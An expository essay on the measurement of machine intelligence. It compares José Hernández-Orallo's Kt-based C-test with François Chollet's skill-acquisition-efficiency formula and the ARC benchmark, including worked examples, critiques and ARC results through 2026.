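# José Hernández-Orallo's Tests of Machine Intelligence and François Chollet's "On the Measure of Intelligence"

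## What Chollet's paper took from Hernández-Orallo

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill at new tasks a system gains relative to the prior knowledge and experience it uses. He also introduced a benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

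José Hernández-Orallo, who holds posts at the University of Cambridge and the Universitat Politècnica de València, had by 2019 spent more than twenty years working on how to measure machine intelligence. In 1998 he and Neus Minaya-Collado presented the C-test, the first working intelligence test to draw on the mathematics of program length. Hernández-Orallo is an author of eight of the 102 works in Chollet's bibliography. But the two men describe the relation between their work quite differently, and judging between their accounts requires knowing what the C-test was.

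### Algorithmic complexity and Levin's Kt

Both men use algorithmic information theory, a branch of computer science that dates from the 1960s. It measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. This length is called the object's algorithmic complexity, or Kolmogorov complexity, which Hernández-Orallo writes as K and Chollet as H.

*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) uses the string 1010101010101010 as an example. A program can produce it by printing "10" eight times. Sixteen coin tosses might instead give 0110001011110100. Most strings produced this way follow no rule shorter than the string itself, so the shortest program simply contains the digits and prints them. At sixteen digits the two programs differ little in length, because the instruction to repeat also takes up room. At a million digits the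 second program is far longer, because it grows by about one bit per toss while the first needs only a larger count.

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so the theory needs a reference machine, the universal computer or language used to measure length. Any universal computer can emulate any other by using a translating program, so switching from one reference machine to another changes a string's complexity by at most a fixed amount, however long the string is. That amount is negligible for long strings, but it can outweigh everything else in the measurement for a test item of half a dozen letters.

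A second difficulty is that no procedure can compute K for every string. To be sure that a program is the shortest, one would have to know what all the shorter ones do, and some of those run for ever without giving any sign that they will. The computer scientist Leonid Levin supplied a way round this in 1973. His measure, Kt, adds the logarithm of the program's running time to its length:

Kt(x) = the minimum, over all programs p that output x, of [length of p in bits + log₂ (steps p takes)]

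Suppose a 20-bit program produces some string in 1,024 steps, and a 25-bit program produces it in 8. Adding each program's length to the base-2 logarithm of its number of steps gives 20 + 10 = 30 for the first and 25 + 3 = 28 for the second. If no program has a lower total, the string's Kt is 28, although its K is at most 20. Counting time also makes Kt computable. Once a search finds a program with a total of 28, it can stop any other program whose total exceeds 28, so it has only finitely many programs to run and a limit on how long to run each.

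Kt also suits testing because an examiner can use it to know how difficult a question is before anybody has tried to answer it. A solver with no idea how a string was produced can try every program in turn, raising the number of steps allowed to each as the search goes on. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, recalls that such a search finds the right program within about 2^length × running time steps. Kt is the logarithm of that figure, so one more point of Kt means, at worst, a search twice as long.

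### The C-test

The C in C-test stands for comprehension. To make the test, Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado generated series of letters with programs in a very small programming language, and used the Kt of each series as the measure of its difficulty. The test-taker sees the beginning of a series and must give the next letter, much as in an ordinary IQ test.

One published item, of difficulty 9, is the series a, d, g, j. Each letter is three places after the one before it, so the answer is m. A harder item, of difficulty 12, is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which alternates between two series. The first, third, fifth and seventh letters are a, z, y, x, which go backwards through the alphabet, wrapping around from a to z. The letters between them are a, c, e, which move forward two places at a time. The next letter belongs to this second series, so it is g. A program for the harder item has to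 track two positions in the alphabet and alternate between them, while the program for a, d, g, j moves a single position by a fixed step. The three-point difference in difficulty corresponds to a blind search eight times as long.

An old objection to such questions is that any finite series can continue in any way, because some rule will always fit. The two authors answered it by admitting only what they called unquestionable items. A series is unquestionable if no rival pattern of similar complexity fits the letters shown and gives a different continuation. Hernández-Orallo illustrates the rule with the series a, b, b, c, c. If the nth letter appears n times, a third c comes next. If a appears once and each later letter twice, d comes next. The two descriptions are about equally long, so the item is excluded. The series a, b, c, a is allowed because every short program that fits it continues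 with b. Showing more letters usually resolves an ambiguity by ruling out the rival patterns. The authors also required the pattern to account for every letter shown, without exceptions.

This improves on the usual practice, in which the setter of an IQ test just has an answer in mind, but it does not entirely remove the setter's choice. A rival answer that takes a long program in one language may take a short one in another, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe concede that the restrictions on items reduced the dependence on the reference machine but did not eliminate it.

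Scoring is simple. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, gives the formula:

score = Σ h^e × (share of series of difficulty h answered correctly)

The sum runs over all the levels of difficulty h, with the same number of randomly chosen series at each. The exponent e sets how much more the harder series count. With e = 0 all levels count equally, so somebody who solves everything up to level 6 and nothing above it scores 6, and somebody who stops at level 3 scores 3. With e = 1 they score 21 and 6.

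Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado gave the test to people who also took a conventional IQ test. People did worse as the computed difficulty rose, and their scores on the two tests were correlated. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe report a "high correlation", while Hernández-Orallo, writing in 2014, calls the results "preliminary". Neither account gives a coefficient or the number of subjects, so the strength of the finding is hard to judge.

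The fall in success is more telling than the correlation with IQ. Psychometricians usually judge how hard a question is by how many people get it wrong. Here the order of difficulty came from the length and running time of programs, and people might well have found the series hard in a different order. The correlation with IQ is less surprising, because letter series are common in IQ tests. Hernández-Orallo reported in 2014 that success was very low from difficulty 8 upwards, yet the same paper rates the series a, d, g, j at 9, and most adults would continue it without trouble. The direction of the curve is therefore safer to rely on than the point where it drops.

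*Tests of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter's 2007 survey of the field, describes the C-test as the only formal definition of intelligence that had so far led to a usable test. The test's designers had planned to give it to machines next, but before they did, other work showed that fairly simple, specialised programs could score respectably on common IQ tests. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe concluded that the C-test also had important limitations and perhaps captured only part of intelligence.

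### The psychometric principles

Chollet starts from the same failure. A developer can look at the questions in an IQ test, solve them in the abstract, and write the solution into a program, much as Thomas Evans did in the 1960s with ANALOGY, a program for geometric analogies. The intelligence on display is then the programmer's. The works Chollet cites for this point include a 2012 article by Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, "IQ tests are not for machines, yet".

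Chollet argues that researchers could use what psychometrics knows about designing tests without using the human tests themselves. His one example of such work is Universal Psychometrics, the proposal by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues to extend the measurement of mental abilities to machines and animals. He then sets out which principles of psychometrics he would keep.

The most important of these psychometric rules is to measure abilities instead of skills. A skill is competence at one task, such as chess. An ability is what enables success at many tasks, including ones the system has never met, so measuring it takes a battery of different tasks instead of a single score. The tasks must also be new to the test-taker. Psychometricians can more or less assume this, since people do not usually rehearse for IQ tests. Chollet makes the condition stricter for machines by requiring that the tasks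 also be new to the system's developers, and he calls success under that condition developer-aware generalisation. This is his most important change to the psychometric rules, and it excludes Evans's approach of writing a program for a known kind of test question.

He also keeps four standards of good testing:

- Reliability: the same system should get the same result at different times and in different laboratories.
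- Validity: the makers of a test should know what it assumes and what a good score predicts, preferably from statistics.
- Standardisation: researchers with the same aim should share the same benchmarks. Psychometricians use the word more for uniform conditions and scoring norms.
- Freedom from bias: a test for humans and machines should not depend on facts that only humans pick up, nor on things like reaction speed, where machines have an advantage that has nothing to do with intelligence.

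Chollet acknowledged that ARC did not meet all of these requirements when he released it. Nobody had yet shown that a good score predicted anything outside the test.

Chollet sets aside two parts of psychometrics. The first is the fixed list of human abilities. The dominant account, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, arranges abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities in the middle and particular skills at the bottom. Chollet maps his own degrees of generalisation onto these layers, but he does not use the number and names of the abilities as a template for machines, because psychologists still argue about them and they may reflect the human case too closely. The second is crystallised ability, meaning what people have acquired through experience, such as reading and writing. Chollet sees no clear line between such abilities and ordinary skills. A system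 that learns efficiently should be able to acquire them, so he would test the learning instead.

Chollet credits Hernández-Orallo and colleagues with extending psychometric evaluation to any intelligent system, and the rest of his argument depends on that step. The four standards did not come from Hernández-Orallo in particular. They are common in psychometrics, and Chollet refers to textbooks on test theory when he introduces them. The idea of giving intelligence tests to computers was not new either. By Chollet's account, somebody had proposed it as early as 1964.

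### Citation and resemblance

In the paper's first footnote, Chollet thanks four people for comments on the draft and names Hernández-Orallo first. Hernández-Orallo therefore read the work before publication, but the footnote does not show what he said about it or whether he agreed.

Chollet's heaviest documented borrowing is from a survey of AI evaluation that Hernández-Orallo published online in August 2016 and that Chollet cites by its print date, 2017. Its subtitle, "from task-oriented to ability-oriented measurement", could also serve as a title for the first part of Chollet's paper. From this survey Chollet takes the paradox that AI research had been very successful at building systems that perform tasks without being intelligent. He also takes Hernández-Orallo's paraphrase of a definition by the AI pioneer John McCarthy, that AI is the attempt to get machines to carry out tasks that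 are new to them and for which nobody has prepared them. Chollet contrasts this with Marvin Minsky's older definition, in terms of tasks that would require intelligence if humans did them, and organises his account of the field's history around the contrast. In discussing the state of evaluation in 2019, he quotes Hernández-Orallo's judgement that ability-oriented approaches were "still very incipient" and complains that the community had largely ignored the survey's recommendations.

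Chollet makes the same complaint on behalf of Hernández-Orallo's book *The Measure of All Minds* (2017), which he recommends to readers in place of his own survey. One chapter, *Intelligence and Algorithmic Information Theory* (2017), covers the theory that Chollet's formula uses. His most precise citation is to another part of the book, section 8.6, where Hernández-Orallo defines the intrinsic difficulty of a task as the effort needed to construct a solution. Chollet describes his own measures of generalisation difficulty as "related" to that concept. This is the only place where he ties one of his definitions to Hernández-Orallo's work.

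Chollet's remaining references to Hernández-Orallo's work are either critical of it or less important to his argument. He says one possible alternative to ARC would be similar to Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's anytime test, which adapts to the test-taker. He groups the C-test with the IQ tests whose format ARC resembles, then cites it as an example of the automatic item generation he wanted to avoid. He introduces Universal Psychometrics with approval but later rejects it for aiming to put all minds on one scale.

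Other similarities between the C-test and ARC have no citation behind them. In both, the solver gets a few examples and has to find the hidden rule, which can be thought of as a short program, so ARC resembles a two-dimensional C-test. Chollet, however, compares ARC's format to Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test from the 1930s, and treats the search for a rule as program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from examples (Hernández-Orallo did co-author one of the two works he cites on that subject). He credits algorithmic complexity to Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin in the 1960s, and refers the reader to general introductions. He also did not adopt the C-test's most distinctive features. ARC tasks have no Kt values, and there is no formal check that they are unquestionable. Chollet allows three attempts at each test grid, partly because a task may be slightly ambiguous,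 whereas the C-test's rules exclude ambiguous items.

Chollet names the C-test as one of three earlier definitions of intelligence based on algorithmic information theory, but says his own approach "represents a very different perspective". He thinks this will be obvious to anyone who knows the others, and does not argue for it there. He is right about the mathematics. Hernández-Orallo used complexity to grade the questions and counted correct answers, while Chollet uses it to compare what a learner knew and was shown with what it had to work out. Chollet's measure also does not count running time.

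In October 2026, Hernández-Orallo wrote that Chollet originally conceived ARC from algorithmic information theory, "following Hernández-Orallo (2017)", although the formalism "plays no operative role in the test". The remark about the formalism is hard to dispute, since Chollet admitted in 2019 that he could offer no figure for the generalisation difficulty of any ARC task. The remark about following Hernández-Orallo is a passing phrase in a survey of related work. It cites the book, not the C-test, and leaves open what Chollet followed. If Hernández-Orallo means the case for testing abilities instead of skills, Chollet's own citations support him. They offer much less support if he means the formula, where the acknowledged link is a single section on difficulty, and almost none if he means the puzzles.

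## Skill-acquisition efficiency and generalisation difficulty

To quantify skill-acquisition efficiency, Chollet has to measure how much information is relevant to a task and separate the learner from the skill it acquires.

### Tasks, systems and skill programs

In Chollet's formalism, a task is anything that generates situations and scores the responses to them. Chess is a task, and each board position is a situation. A single ARC puzzle is also a task, and its input grids are the situations. The learner, which Chollet calls the intelligent system, writes a skill program, and that program takes in each situation and returns a response. For an ARC puzzle, the intelligent system might be software that searches for programs, and the skill program would be the code it finds for turning that one puzzle's input grids into output grids.

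Training runs in a loop. The task generates a situation, the system writes a skill program without having seen the situation, and the program responds. The task returns a score and some feedback, which may be complete, partial, delayed or blank, and the system updates itself before the next round. When the task stops supplying situations, the system writes one last skill program. In the evaluation phase, this program responds to a new series of situations. It can store information in a working memory, but it gets no feedback, and the system that wrote it takes no further part. The program's skill is its average total score over all possible evaluation runs.

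Chollet freezes the program during evaluation so that he can attribute skill to the program and intelligence to the system that wrote it. He warns against picturing this evaluation as a school exam. A child is still thinking during an exam, so Chollet would model the exam as more training with blank feedback.

### The formula

Every quantity in the measure refers to one program, Sol, the shortest skill program that reaches a chosen level of skill in evaluation. H(Sol) is its length in bits. H(Sol | X) is the length of the shortest program that produces Sol when given X as input. It is close to zero if X already contains the solution and about as large as H(Sol) if X is irrelevant.

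Two other programs come into the formulas. TrainSol is the shortest program that gets the best possible score on the training situations, and S₀ is the intelligent system as it stood before training. Chollet then defines:

generalisation difficulty = H(Sol | TrainSol, S₀) / H(Sol)

priors = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | S₀)] / H(Sol)

experience = Σ [H(Sol | Sₜ) − H(Sol | Sₜ, dataₜ)] / H(Sol)

The sum runs over the training steps. Sₜ is the system at step t, and dataₜ is the situation, response and feedback of that step.

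Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that someone would still have to write, given both the system's initial state, S₀, and the shortest program that fits the training situations. Chollet also gives a simpler version without S₀. Including S₀ makes the measure developer-aware, because whatever the developers built in no longer counts as something the system had to work out.

Priors include only relevant information, so a large store of useless facts adds almost nothing to a system's priors. Experience includes only information that is relevant and still new to the system. If a fast learner absorbs all it needs in ten steps, ninety more steps of the same lessons add nothing to its experience. All hundred steps count for a slow learner that needs them, because it still hasn't fully absorbed the facts being repeated.

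Chollet's wording does not always match these formulas. He describes generalisation difficulty as the fraction of the solution's complexity "explained" by the training solution, but the formula gives the fraction left unexplained. His reasoning supports the formula. He says a task has zero difficulty if the shortest training program already does well enough in evaluation, and in that case the training program explains everything. For priors, the mismatch is reversed. The formula gives the share that the initial system explains, but part of his description refers to the length of the program that leads from the initial system to the solution, which measures the share left unexplained. The formulas are consistent with each other and with his reasoning, so they are more reliable than his wording.

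The full measure combines the three quantities:

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill threshold × Σ probability × difficulty / (priors + experience)]

The sum includes only the curricula, or possible courses of training, that bring the system up to the threshold. A system that reaches the threshold half the time therefore gets roughly half the credit. The tester chooses the value of each task, and a tester measuring human-like intelligence would give no weight to tasks that play no part in human life. Chollet also gives a variant that replaces the fixed threshold with the highest skill the system can reach.

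### Three learners

Suppose a task's shortest solution takes 100 bits, and the value, threshold and probability are all 1. Learner A starts with 20 relevant bits and receives 40 more in training. The shortest training program, together with what A started with, leaves 40 bits of the solution unexplained. Learner B is the same except that it is slower and has to see some facts twice, so its experience comes to 60 bits. System C's developers give it 95 of the 100 bits, and it gains 5 in training.

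| | Difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

All three reach the same level of skill, but C's preloading lowers its score in two ways. Its priors enlarge the denominator, and they also shrink the numerator, because at most 5 bits of the solution can remain unexplained given C's initial contents. With A's difficulty of 0.4, C would have scored 0.4, not far behind B, so most of the penalty comes from making the difficulty developer-aware.

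A C-test score would not separate the three, because it depends only on which series a system gets right, not on how the system acquired the ability. New items stop a system from memorising the answers, but a developer can still build in a method for solving letter series. But the C-test has the advantage of requiring only the test-taker's answers, whereas Chollet's formula requires a complete description of the system before training, which nobody can supply for a human being.

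### Difficulty in the task or in the solution

In 2014 Hernández-Orallo asked what difficulty should mean once a test goes beyond letter series. In a letter series, the program that generates the letters is also the thing the solver has to find, so the task and its solution have the same complexity. In a game they can differ widely. Imagine a game with a thousand rules that a player can always win by pressing the same button. Its description is long, but its solution is tiny, and the game is easy. Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence had weighted each environment by the complexity of the environment itself. Hernández-Orallo argued that this was the wrong way to generalise the C-test, and proposed instead:

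difficulty = length of the shortest policy whose expected score is at least 1 − ε

A policy is a program for acting in the task. Scores run from 0 to 1, and ε is the tolerance. In his example, the pass mark is 0.9 and the shortest policy that reaches it has length 12, so the difficulty is 12 regardless of how long the task's description is.

It follows from this definition that an agent whose program is 80 bits long must fail every task of difficulty above 80. If it passed one, it would itself be an 80-bit solution, so the task's difficulty would be at most 80. The sum of an agent's results over all difficulty levels is therefore finite. Hernández-Orallo points out that counting running time, as Levin's Kt does, removes this guarantee, because a very short policy might succeed after an enormous number of steps.

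Chollet calls generalisation difficulty "related" to Hernández-Orallo's idea of intrinsic difficulty. In Hernández-Orallo's formula, the length of the shortest policy that reaches a pass mark is the same quantity as Chollet's H(Sol), apart from notation. But Chollet divides by this length, so his measure gives the proportion of the solution left unexplained. A task that leaves 4 bits unexplained out of 10 has a generalisation difficulty of 0.4, and so does a task that leaves 40 out of 100, although a blind search for the missing 40 bits would take about 69 billion times as long as a search for the missing 4. Hernández-Orallo's 2026 version of the C-test comes closer to Chollet's numerator, because it counts only the bits needed beyond the terms already shown, but it doesn't convert them to a proportion and it adds the logarithm of the running time.

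### Whether the simplest pattern is the right one

On the C-test, the correct answer is the one given by the simplest pattern. Chollet thinks simplicity is a poor guide when a task requires real generalisation. The shortest program that fits past data leaves out everything not needed to fit that data, and some of what it leaves out might have been useful later. He compares it to a ten-year-old who has learned only the behaviour that would have earned the most sweets so far. Under his definitions, a system that always produces the simplest program consistent with its data can do well only on tasks with zero generalisation difficulty.

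Chollet's example uses three labelled points on a line. The training data are x = −0.75, labelled False, and x = 0.15, labelled True. One of the shortest rules that fits them is "x is greater than 0". The third point, x = −0.1, is True, so the rule fails. A program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one labels it correctly, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75. Chollet concludes that this longer program was better prepared.

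The arithmetic is correct, but the example doesn't fully support Chollet's conclusion. With two points on a line, copying the nearest label is the same as asking whether x is greater than −0.3, the midpoint between them. Both programs therefore draw a single boundary, and one draws it at a number that is shorter to write. The two training points fit both boundaries equally well. If the third point had been False, the short rule would have succeeded and the nearest-neighbour program would have failed. The example proves that the simplest rule can be wrong, which few people would dispute, but it gives no reason to expect that storing the data works better in general.

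The C-test's rule of unquestionability would exclude this item. Two rules of similar length fit the data but predict different next cases, so the examiner would have to show more points until both rules gave the same answer. Hernández-Orallo explains in 2026 why this usually works for series. The description "the odd numbers" stays the same length however many terms the examiner shows. A rule with exceptions gets longer if it needs more of them, and a plain list grows with every term. Given enough terms, these alternatives become too long to be viable.

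This answers Chollet's example but not his wider complaint. The C-test includes only items on which the simplest pattern is right, so it cannot show how a system copes when the simplest pattern is wrong. For an unquestionable series, the shortest program that fits the visible letters also gives the next one, which means every item in the test has a generalisation difficulty of zero or close to it. The numerator of Chollet's formula is then also about zero, and so is every test-taker's intelligence score.

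That result also counts against the formula, because people do find the harder series hard. They struggle to find the short program, which Chollet's definition takes as given in the form of TrainSol. Hernández-Orallo's difficulty measures the work of finding the pattern, while Chollet's measures how far the pattern in the training data falls short of what the learner will need, so a task can be high on either scale and low on the other.

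A few faulty items in the 2026 C-test illustrate the disagreement. One was partly built on the last digits of the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The five terms shown all came from numbers below 10, so they didn't reveal that only the last digit was kept, and the test-takers followed the simpler reading. Hernández-Orallo counts this as a flaw in the item, but on Chollet's definitions the item is a task with some generalisation difficulty, which the test-takers failed. Hernández-Orallo's verdict seems fairer here, since any solver, however intelligent, would have had to guess the extra step or bring it as prior knowledge.

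An ARC puzzle also has zero generalisation difficulty if the simplest rule that fits its demonstrations solves its test grid. Chollet listed simplicity among the criteria a solver might use to choose between candidate programs, but he did not expect it to work well on ARC by itself. Which program is simplest also depends on the programming language. The intended rule is short in a language with built-in commands for objects and symmetry, but in a language without them, an unintended rule that happens to fit the demonstrations might be shorter.

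### From the formula to a benchmark

In *On a measure of intelligence*, Gurevich (2024) makes this dependence on language his main objection to the mathematics. Changing the reference machine shifts a complexity by at most a constant, but generalisation difficulty is a ratio, and adding a constant to both its terms can change it greatly. If the numerator is 1 bit and the denominator 100, the difficulty is 0.01. In a language where every program needs a million extra bits, the same task has a difficulty of 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, or almost exactly 1. Such a language is perverse, and Gurevich accepts that one could in principle agree on a sensible one. The same padding would leave the order of C-test items unchanged, because it adds the same amount to each item's complexity and the ordering involves no division.

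Gurevich's other objection would remain even if everyone agreed on a language. H is uncomputable, and no procedure can even approximate it within a fixed margin of error for all strings. If one could, subtracting the margin from its estimates would give a computable lower bound on complexity that rises without limit, which a known theorem rules out. Gurevich adds that Chollet proves no theorems with the formalism, and concludes that it can serve as inspiration but not as a foundation. Kt avoids the computability problem but can require a lot of computation. In 2014 Hernández-Orallo quoted a complaint from other researchers that grading one 15-symbol program for the C-test had meant running over 2 trillion programs. He replied that an examiner can do such work before the test, as psychometricians do when they select good questions.

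Chollet expected researchers to use a computable approximation. Alspector (2021), in *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty*, tried to approximate the whole fraction. He replaces the length of the shortest program with the length of a compressed file, and generalisation difficulty with the amount of editing needed to turn an agent's old model of a task into its new one. He sketches how this might work for knowledge graphs, curve fitting and neural networks, but reports no experiments. His formula for priors also seems to be reversed, because it subtracts the compressed length of everything the agent knew beforehand, whereas Chollet subtracts the length of what the agent still lacked. An agent that began with 95 of the 100 bits it needed would therefore have priors of 0.05 instead of 0.95.

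In *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023) calculated numerical values, but only for the difficulty term. From a vast space of possible solutions, they take those that fit the training data perfectly and consider what fraction also perform well on new data. The difficulty is the negative logarithm of that fraction. If one in 1,024 of the solutions that fit also generalises, the learner needs 10 bits of information from outside the training data. Like Chollet, they measure the information required beyond the training data, but they consider every solution that fits instead of the shortest one, and they do not divide by the length of the solution.

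Boopathy and colleagues estimate about 10⁴¹ bits for ImageNet, a standard test of photograph recognition, and about 10¹⁴⁵ for Omniglot, in which a system sees one example each of 20 handwritten characters and must then recognise new examples of them. The ranking fits Chollet's own choice of simple images and very few examples. The figures are hard to take literally because they far exceed the size of any practical model and depend heavily on how fine-grained the hypothetical solutions are allowed to be, a choice that plays much the same role as the choice of reference machine. Boopathy and colleagues say they did not design the measure to be precise, and they did not apply it to ARC.

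ARC handles the terms of the formula more simply. Chollet thought it generally impractical to quantify prior knowledge in full, so he recommended comparing only systems with similar priors and listed the priors ARC assumes. He limited experience by giving each puzzle a small fixed set of demonstrations, 3.3 on average. The scoring does not include generalisation difficulty. The score is the share of puzzles solved, which is the C-test's formula with a single level of difficulty. Hernández-Orallo's remark about the unused formalism therefore applies to the scoring, but the concern with priors and experience did shape the design.

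Chollet suggested a format closer to his definition, in which a test-taker could keep requesting new inputs for a puzzle and receiving feedback until it answered reliably, and would be scored on how much feedback it needed. To fill in the missing difficulty figures, he planned to record how well many people did on each puzzle and compare the results with an approximation of his formula. A strong correlation would have given the formula its first empirical support. The plan would also have graded puzzles by how many people failed them, a practice that the C-test's computed difficulties were meant to replace.

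## Prior knowledge and the making of test tasks

Chollet and Hernández-Orallo both cite an IQ-test program written as a student project at Monash University in Melbourne. Sanghi and Dowe (2003) report in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* that the program, about 960 lines long, averaged 96.27 on twelve tests, while the average person scores about 100.

### The program that passed IQ tests

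The program identified the type of question from keywords, such as "number" together with "sequence", and then applied a method written for that type. It checked a number series for an arithmetic progression, a geometric progression, a Fibonacci series and a few other standard patterns, and continued whichever fitted. It tried the entries in a word list to find letters that would complete two words.

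Sanghi and Dowe had not yet written methods for most other types of question, including number matrices, odd-one-outs and anything with pictures. When the program could not handle a question with n possible answers, they gave it 1/n of a mark, the average result of guessing. They also retyped most of the questions into a form the program could read. The program scored between 95 and 112.5 on eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, but 59 and 60 on two others. It did worst on tests of language and general knowledge.

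*IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) reports that Sanghi and Dowe's program could score slightly better than humans on the C-test and solved some items with a high computed difficulty. The paper compares the effect on the research plan to "a fatal torpedo". The difficulty was computed using Levin's Kt, which assumes a blind search, but the program had the common patterns built in and only had to check which one fitted. The computed difficulty was therefore a poor guide to how hard an item would be for the program.

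Hernández-Orallo and Dowe concluded in 2010 that the C-test was not universal, meaning that it did not cover the whole of intelligence. In their 2012 article, they blamed the unstated assumptions behind IQ tests, whose designers assume abilities that nearly all people have but machines may lack. They wanted tests that assumed less. Chollet concluded instead that a tester has to control what the system and its developers know beforehand.

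### Core Knowledge and developer-aware generalisation

Chollet argues that developers can "buy" skill by writing knowledge into a system or giving it more training data. He imagines a system with a table of video game situations and good responses to them. In a new situation, the system looks up the most similar one in the table. With enough recorded play, it could master almost any game but would hardly be able to generalise.

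Sanghi and Dowe's program passed some tests it had not seen before, so by the usual standard of machine learning it did generalise. Chollet calls this system-centric generalisation, because the term takes into account only what the system has encountered. But the developers had studied many IQ tests and knew which types of question to expect. Developer-aware generalisation treats the developer as part of the system, so answering new questions of a familiar type is not enough to show it.

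Secret tasks still require background knowledge. Chollet cites the No Free Lunch theorem, which shows that all optimisation methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems. A method that does well on the problems people care about must therefore start with suitable assumptions about them. Chollet concludes that a test should list the knowledge it requires, and that a test of human-like intelligence should require only knowledge humans are born with.

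He took his list from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology associated with Elizabeth Spelke. It describes four sets of innate notions:

- Objects hold together, continue to exist, and affect one another only by contact.
- Some objects are agents, which have goals and pursue them efficiently.
- Small numbers of things can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, and an inside and outside.

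This rules out language, pictures of cats and even arrows, because people have to learn what an arrow means. Chollet also recommended against using such a test on AI systems with more prior knowledge than the list allows. He acknowledged that psychologists had not settled exactly what is innate, and that ARC might not capture it correctly.

The choice of reference machine determines what knowledge the C-test assumes. If the machine's programming language has an instruction for moving to the next letter of the alphabet, the series a, d, g, j has a short program. Without that instruction, the program would have to spell out the alphabet, and the item would count as harder. This makes the assumptions exact, whereas nobody can calculate whether a puzzle stays within Core Knowledge. But the language need not match what test-takers know. Because people have to learn the alphabet, Chollet's rules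 would exclude every letter series in the C-test. Hernández-Orallo moved further from those rules in 2026 by using language models, which contain a great deal of human culture, as reference machines.

### An ARC puzzle

The original ARC has 1,000 puzzles, of which 400 are for training, 400 are for public evaluation and 200 are private. Each has a few demonstration pairs and usually one test grid. Grids range from 1 × 1 to 30 × 30 cells and use up to ten colours. The solver has to decide the size of the answer grid and fill in every cell correctly.

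In one puzzle, each input grid contains a red shape and a blue shape with a gap between them. In the output grid, the red shape has moved towards the blue one until the two touch. To find this rule, the solver first has to see the coloured cells as two objects rather than separate squares. It then has to recognise the red shape in the output as the same object in a new place, and work out what determines where it stops. The rule "move the red shape four cells" might fit one demonstration but would fail on another with a wider gap, while "move it until it touches the blue shape" works for any gap. The puzzle uses the notions of objects, contact and direction, and a person can solve it without having learned any words or symbols.

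### Hand-made and generated tasks

Chollet made most of the ARC puzzles by hand and considered the C-test's automatic generation a weakness. He argued that if one fixed program produces all the items, a developer who reverse-engineers it can solve them all. The program is probably simple, since somebody had to write it, and it limits how varied the items can be. Developers can also use it to generate unlimited practice material.

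This objection is only partly right about the C-test. Someone who knew exactly how Hernández-Orallo generated the series would still have to find which program produced a particular one. Kt already measures difficulty for a solver who knows the language, and each extra point can double the search. Reverse-engineering therefore helps most with easy items, but the original test's items had to be easy enough for people. Its designers used difficulties from 7 to 14, because items below 7 looked trivial to them and items above 14 were very challenging. Sanghi and Dowe's program did well in that range without reverse-engineering anything, because IQ tests already used many of the patterns.

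Hernández-Orallo argues that generating test items has advantages over making them by hand. The examiner knows each item's difficulty in advance, can exclude rival answers, and can make new items when old ones leak into training data. The examiner can also make items that no existing person or machine can solve, by starting from the answer and working back to the question.

Chollet conceded part of this case in 2019. He wrote that making puzzles by hand is slow and makes their difficulty hard to control, and that a test of developer-aware generalisation needs a constant supply of new ones. He suggested that a "teacher" program might generate them, provided it kept learning and drew on an outside source of complexity such as the real world. His objection was therefore to a fixed generator. That objection applies less to Hernández-Orallo's 2026 generator, in which a language model invents patterns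 from a growing list of subjects, than to his original one.

### ARC's record from 2019 to 2026

Chollet expected that a public competition would soon reveal any shortcut to solving ARC. In the first one, held in 2020, the winning program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written grid operations. Chollet and his colleagues later reported that the entries together had solved 49% of the puzzles, using variations of the same brute-force approach. A method that Chollet did not regard as intelligent could therefore solve about half of the hidden puzzles, even though a person had designed each one separately.

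The first version nevertheless lasted until December 2024, when OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7% on a set of unpublished puzzles. The initial cost estimate was about $20 per puzzle. With roughly 172 times as much computation, o3 scored 87.5%, which at the same rate would have cost more than $3,000 per puzzle. Chollet's 2019 formula does not count computation, but ARC Prize, the organisation he co-founded to run the benchmark, now plots scores against cost on its *Leaderboard*.

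Chollet regarded the o3 result as a real advance, because the model could adapt to unfamiliar tasks in a way that earlier language models could not. But it still failed some very easy puzzles, and he did not consider it artificial general intelligence (AGI). He wrote that AGI will have arrived when it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same format but with puzzles designed to resist brute-force search and a better human baseline. For the original ARC, Chollet had relied on three people with high IQs, and at least one of them solved each puzzle. This showed that the puzzles were solvable, but not how well a typical person would do. If three people each solve 80% of the puzzles, and their mistakes are independent, together they will miss fewer than 1%. For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers tested more than 400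 members of the public and kept puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. Individuals averaged about 60%, so calling the puzzles solvable by humans still did not mean that most people could solve all of them.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the ARC-AGI-2 contest rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026. Four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. The entry uses several copies of a language model to write and test programs that transform the grids, and a further stage revises their answers.

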